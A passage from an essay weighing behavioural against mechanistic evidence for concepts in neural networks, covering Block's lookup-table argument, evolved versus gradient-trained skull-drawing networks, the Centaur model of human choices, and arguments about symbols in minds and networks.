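The taxi models failed a test of their answers although they had represented the right intersection. Conversely, a system could give all the right answers with nothing inside that deserves to be called a concept. The standard example is a machine that Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981, which philosophers now call Blockhead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, they often present it as a knockdown objection to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

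### A machine that looks up its replies

Block set out to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He limited the conversations to an hour. People can type only so fast, and English has a finite number of words, so there are finitely many hour-long conversations. A very large team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one party's replies make sense. The machine uses the list as follows:

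1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.
4. This continues until the hour is up.

The programmers did all their thinking in advance and never see the interrogator's questions. If the machine makes a good pun, one of them thought of it. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. The play is brilliant, but it isn't evidence of that person's intelligence.

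Harder questions would not expose the machine, because the list already covers everything anyone could type in an hour. More elaborate tests would not expose it either, because the programmers could make the replies to a question and its negation consistent, and give two routes to the same intersection the same continuations.

Block accepts that an intelligent system could work differently from people. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose minds process information quite differently, and says it would be crude chauvinism to deny their intelligence. His argument rules out only one way of producing the replies. He admits that he can say little about what the machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of processing.

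### Is the table too big to matter?

The usual objection is that no such machine could exist. Block himself guesses that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. That makes

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A more economical version stores a single reply to each remark, so that only the interrogator's sentences multiply. If those are half of the hundred, the table still needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries.

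Block replies that his opponents were analysing what intelligence is, and that a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute an analysis. But Turing may not have offered an analysis. According to Copeland and Proudfoot, whose view McDermott (2013) recounts in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, Turing claimed only that a machine that does well in the test thinks. No lookup table could do well in the actual world.

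Someone testing real networks only needs to consider networks that could actually exist. Even a black-and-white picture of 32 by 32 points can take 2¹⁰²⁴ forms, about 10³⁰⁸. Lovering and Pavlick had 18,000 training pictures, so a network that names new pictures correctly cannot be looking them up one by one.

One could also add a size limit to the definition. McDermott reports a proposal by Dowe and Hájek that a program should have to compress its information about the world, which a giant table does not do. Block replies to a similar suggestion that it concedes his main point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also describes a machine that, instead of using a table, calculates the movements of every particle in a person's body and makes a robot behave accordingly. Block thinks this machine would not be intelligent either, but that is much less obvious, since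 the calculation would include everything the person's brain does.

McDermott disputes the intuition that the table is stupid. Suppose cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind. Software can automatically speed up a program by working out results in advance and storing them. If the conversation is limited to an hour, this process could turn the model into Block's table without anyone having thought up the replies. McDermott argues that the table might then be an optimised version of an intelligent program, with "the same intelligence, just a shorter lifespan".

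This reply is doubtful for concepts in Fodor's sense, because optimisation of this kind keeps the outputs but discards the steps that produced them. If software turned the three-slot "dax" system into a table of pictures and names, every name would still be correct, but the table would have no layout slot to empty.

### Can a table pass the other tests?

A plain table of pictures and names fails the other three unit tests because it has no separate constituents. But the table could be moved inside `encode`. Suppose people looked at every possible picture and entered a record for each in a table, such as (horizontal, oval, smooth), and `encode` looks up the record. The rest works as in the three-slot system. This machine passes all four tests because they operate on the finished record, regardless of how `encode` produced it.

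It is less clear than in Block's case that the machine lacks the concept "oval", because it uses one symbol for all ovals and its answers depend on that symbol. Someone who separates concepts from perception, as Lovering and Pavlick do, could say that the table only replaces the machine's perception. A critic could answer that recognising ovals is a large part of having the concept, and that people did all the recognising. The example does not refute Lovering and Pavlick, who never claimed that their tests were sufficient.

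An intervention inside `encode` would reveal the table, because changing one entry affects only one picture, whereas changing an oval detector affects every picture with ovals in it. Interventions can therefore detect cheats that output tests miss, provided that they target the right place and that the map between the network and the algorithm is restricted. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such restrictions, almost any network can be made to match almost any algorithm.

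### Two networks that draw the same skull

Real networks are far too small to be Block's table, but they can still produce a single regularity by several unrelated means. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this by comparing pairs of small networks that draw the same picture.

Each network draws only one picture. It takes a point's x and y coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the point's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every point produces the whole picture, which therefore shows all of the network's outputs at once. This would be impossible for a language model.

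One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The program made the next generation by randomly changing the parents' networks, sometimes adding units or links. Over many generations, with no set target, visitors arrived at a skull, a butterfly and an apple, among thousands of other pictures.

To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved one as a series of ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then gave these layers new random weights and trained them by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce errors. They used all 65,536 points of the picture and trained for 100,000 steps. The trained network produces a skull that looks the same as the original.

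The networks look very different inside. Kumar and colleagues made a map for each unit by colouring every point of the picture according to how active the unit was there. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the maps form a disorderly patchwork, and the left and right sides match only in the output, after 12 layers without symmetry.

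Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem around the top of the apple. In the trained networks, nearly every change distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. Weights that changed the size of the apple also changed the stem.

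A small invented example shows how equal outputs can hide such a difference. Let B(t) be a bump that equals 1 when t is 0 and falls to 0 at a distance of 0.25. Two networks draw a pair of bright eyes, at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5:

reused: brightness = a × B(|x| − 0.5)

separate: brightness = a × B(x + 0.5) + b × B(x − 0.5)

With a and b both set to 1, the formulas agree at every point from −1 to 1. Doubling a separates them:

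| Network | Eyes before the change (left, right) | Eyes after doubling a |
|---|---|---|
| reused | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| separate | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |

The evolved networks can use a similar shortcut. Their units can apply the function 2e^(−x²) − 1, which has the same value for x and −x, so whatever a later unit computes from it is symmetrical unless another input breaks the symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation "fractured", because separate parts do what one part could do, and "entangled", because those parts interfere with things they should leave alone. These are roughly the failures that `is_token_of_type` and `is_modular` are meant to detect. Changing the weights revealed them immediately, but comparing the finished pictures would never have done so, even though that comparison covered every input. The case therefore counts against tests of outputs alone and in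 favour of tests that intervene on the network. These interventions also went further than Lovering and Pavlick's, since they could alter any weight and did not require anyone to name a concept first.

### How far does the skull generalise?

A concept might lie along a direction in a layer rather than in a single unit or weight. Kumar and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They redrew the trained skull network's layers along their main directions of variation, which made the pictures only slightly more orderly. When they changed groups of weights in random directions, the evolved skull again changed in orderly ways, but the trained one did not. Networks built only from the more common units that turn negative sums into zero were also disorganised.

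The comparison also covers only three pictures and relies on how orderly the results look to a human eye. Kumar and colleagues chose which weight changes to illustrate, though they tried to show both kinds of network at their best and published the full set. Neither network can recognise a skull, so it would be odd to say that either has the concept "skull".

The cause of the difference is also uncertain. The evolved networks started small and had no fixed target, and people selected them by taste. When Woolley and Stanley had earlier used the same evolutionary method to reproduce specific target pictures, the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals. Having a fixed target may therefore matter more than using gradient descent.

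Training a network to draw one skull also does little to favour a single representation of symmetry. If the network had to draw thousands of skulls, reusing one representation might be the easier solution. Kumar and colleagues leave that experiment for later. Li and Webb's small transformers showed stronger signs of a reusable role variable after training on more patterns, which suggests that variety can matter a great deal.

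For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on uneven performance. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals in all three trials. Kumar and colleagues infer that it had separate procedures for adding different things. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but they correctly point out that it might still have had separate procedures that all worked. Even GPT-3's mistake was weak evidence of separate procedures, though, because a model with a single procedure for adding could misread one of the questions.

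Kumar and colleagues expect fractured networks to be worse at learning new things and at producing original work. This is plausible, because most small changes to the trained network's weights ruin its picture of a skull. But they did not train both networks on another picture to see which learned faster.

### Matching a model of human choices

Evidence from outputs is often a statistical match with people, which is much weaker than a perfect copy. For example, Binz and colleagues trained the language model Llama 3.1 further on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts people's choices well, and its developers proposed it as a candidate for a unified model of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) calls this step an "ascription fallacy", meaning a claim about mechanisms inferred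 from a match in behaviour. The paper presents LAPITHS as a framework for checking such claims.

Their main demonstration uses a game with two choices per round. The player picks one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. There the player picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. The chances of treasure drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning. A model's score is the average, over all choices, of

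−log(probability that the model gave to the person's choice)

Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores log 2, or 0.69. The table's last column converts each score back into a typical probability. Da Pelo and colleagues gave five ordinary language models written information about the game's rewards, which the models could retrieve while playing, but did not train them on human choices.

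| System | Score | Typical probability of the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with retrieval | 0.54 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 with retrieval | 0.55 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with retrieval | 0.58 | 56% |
| a cognitive model of the game | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.63 | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, current reward withheld | 0.67 | 51% |
| GPT-5.1, current reward withheld | 0.69 | 50% |

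Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that systems without human-like mechanisms can come close to Centaur's fit. The last two rows weaken this conclusion considerably. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed information about the current round's reward, the fit almost disappeared. People learn a round's reward only after choosing, so the models may have had information that no player had. The comparison with Centaur is also approximate, because they estimated probabilities by asking each of the other models the same question 150 times, while Centaur's came directly from the model. Four of the five systems still did significantly worse than Centaur.

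A more basic difficulty is that all the rival systems, like Centaur, are large language models. Their success suggests that Centaur's special training was not essential, but it does not show that a system without cognition can do the same, unless one already assumes that language models lack cognition. A lookup table or a few simple rules would have been a better comparison.

A second part of the framework scores a model's mechanisms. Da Pelo and colleagues list four features that theories of human learning imply for this game:

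- updating one's estimates after every reward;
- planning with the odds that a rocket reaches each planet;
- remembering a choice until its result arrives;
- having a small memory.

They credit Centaur only with remembering, so it scores 0.17 out of 1 for structure, compared with 0.96 for matching human performance. But they concluded from the model's general design that it does not plan with the odds, without looking for those odds in its representations. The taxi models' design contains no explicit map either, yet Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found one in the models by probing and swapping. The list also measures likeness to people, so Block's Martians could score badly on it and still have every concept that people have.

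In a third demonstration, Da Pelo and colleagues gave the models an example profile of activity in 14 brain regions. The models then wrote down their own estimates for these regions at each choice, and the estimates closely resembled human scans. This shows how easily a correlation with brain activity can arise, and it provides little evidence about what the models represent.

### Must the evidence come from inside?

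Lovering and Pavlick started from the view that a concept is whatever meets the specification at the computational level. On this view, the two skull networks differ because they respond differently when someone changes them, and a specification could require one response and not the other. A network that passed a complete set of such tests would therefore have the concept. But it is hard to know when the set is complete. The four tests are not a complete set, as the relocated table shows, and a network that cheats in some other way might pass a longer list.

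Lepori and colleagues start from the definition of compositionality, which concerns a system's representations, not its behaviour. They argue that failing to generalise doesn't prove a network has no separate parts, since a system with explicit symbols can fail too, as naive Bayes does when colours are misleading. Success is also ambiguous, because the network may have matched the input to a stored template. They therefore looked for the parts in the weights. This argument persuades only those who accept the definition. Someone who regards concepts as abilities could grant that the skull networks are built differently and ask which ability the trained one lacks. Kumar and colleagues would answer that it lacks the ability to learn and invent further pictures, which could be tested.

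According to Beckmann and Queloz, evidence about mechanisms has made it hard to maintain the sceptical view that language models are real-world approximations of Blockhead, replaying memorised text and word statistics. They accept that models do some of this, but point to "grokking", in which a model that seems only to have memorised its training examples suddenly starts to get new ones right, typically as its internal complexity falls. A compact procedure replaces something like a table, which is the reverse of McDermott's optimisation.

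They also set a standard for representation: something inside a model must play a causal role in the model's behaviour towards a thing, and that role must explain why the model succeeds. Their main example is the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When Templeton and colleagues set its activation to ten times the normal maximum, the model said that its physical form was the bridge. This clearly shows a causal effect, but it is weaker evidence about how the model ordinarily answers questions about the bridge, because the activation never gets that high in normal use.

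Beckmann and Queloz suggest asking which mechanism carries out a given task, since simple and sophisticated mechanisms coexist in one model. The same network might use a general concept of addition for one sum and a memorised answer for another, and a single verdict on whether it "has" addition would hide this difference. Researchers would still need behavioural tests to find out which inputs the model handles correctly before looking for the mechanism that produces its answers.

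Da Pelo and colleagues also want both structural and behavioural evidence, but they combine the two in one weighted score, which can hide a failure. Centaur's overall score of 0.42, for example, combines a very good behavioural match with a very poor structure. Separate pass-or-fail tests, like Lovering and Pavlick's, keep such results apart.

### The same standards for people

The case for symbols in the human mind has always relied heavily on behaviour, since nobody has seen symbols in a human head. Griffiths and colleagues list three kinds of evidence that cognitive scientists have used: people combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce endlessly many new sentences, and learn from very few examples. They argue that modern networks do all three to a comparable degree when researchers hold them to the same standards as people.

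The comparison does not require perfect performance, because people also fall short of the symbolic ideal. They lose track of sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. Both people and language models judge the logic of an argument less accurately when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world. Networks trained on many small learning problems can reproduce people's mixture of rule-following and shortcuts better than purely symbolic models.

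Learning from few examples is the least secure of the three. A language model may pick up a new task from a handful of examples, but only after training on trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps 10 to 100 million. Models trained on a child's amount of text are much less impressive. Griffiths and colleagues answer that long training can give a network the expectations that make later learning fast, but they do not claim that it acquires those expectations as a child does.

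On their argument, anyone who infers symbols from people's behaviour must either accept the same behaviour as evidence of symbols in networks, or concede that networks can produce it without symbols and that it therefore no longer shows that people have them. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that symbols were the only known mechanism for systematic thought. A defender of that view now needs either another kind of evidence about people or a demonstration that the networks have developed symbols during training, as the attention heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama partly suggest.

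Griffiths and colleagues place symbols at Marr's computational level, where logic and grammar describe the problems that people and networks solve. Something that is not symbolic may solve those problems approximately. To test this, they propose tasks unlike anything in a model's training data, on which researchers would compare errors, hesitations and explanations as well as correct answers. They also want more work on the mechanisms inside networks. They consider it still an open question whether a close match in behaviour requires a match in mechanism. Block's machine, a table of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, shows that in principle it does not, but such a table is a poor guide to what a brain or a network of limited size can do.
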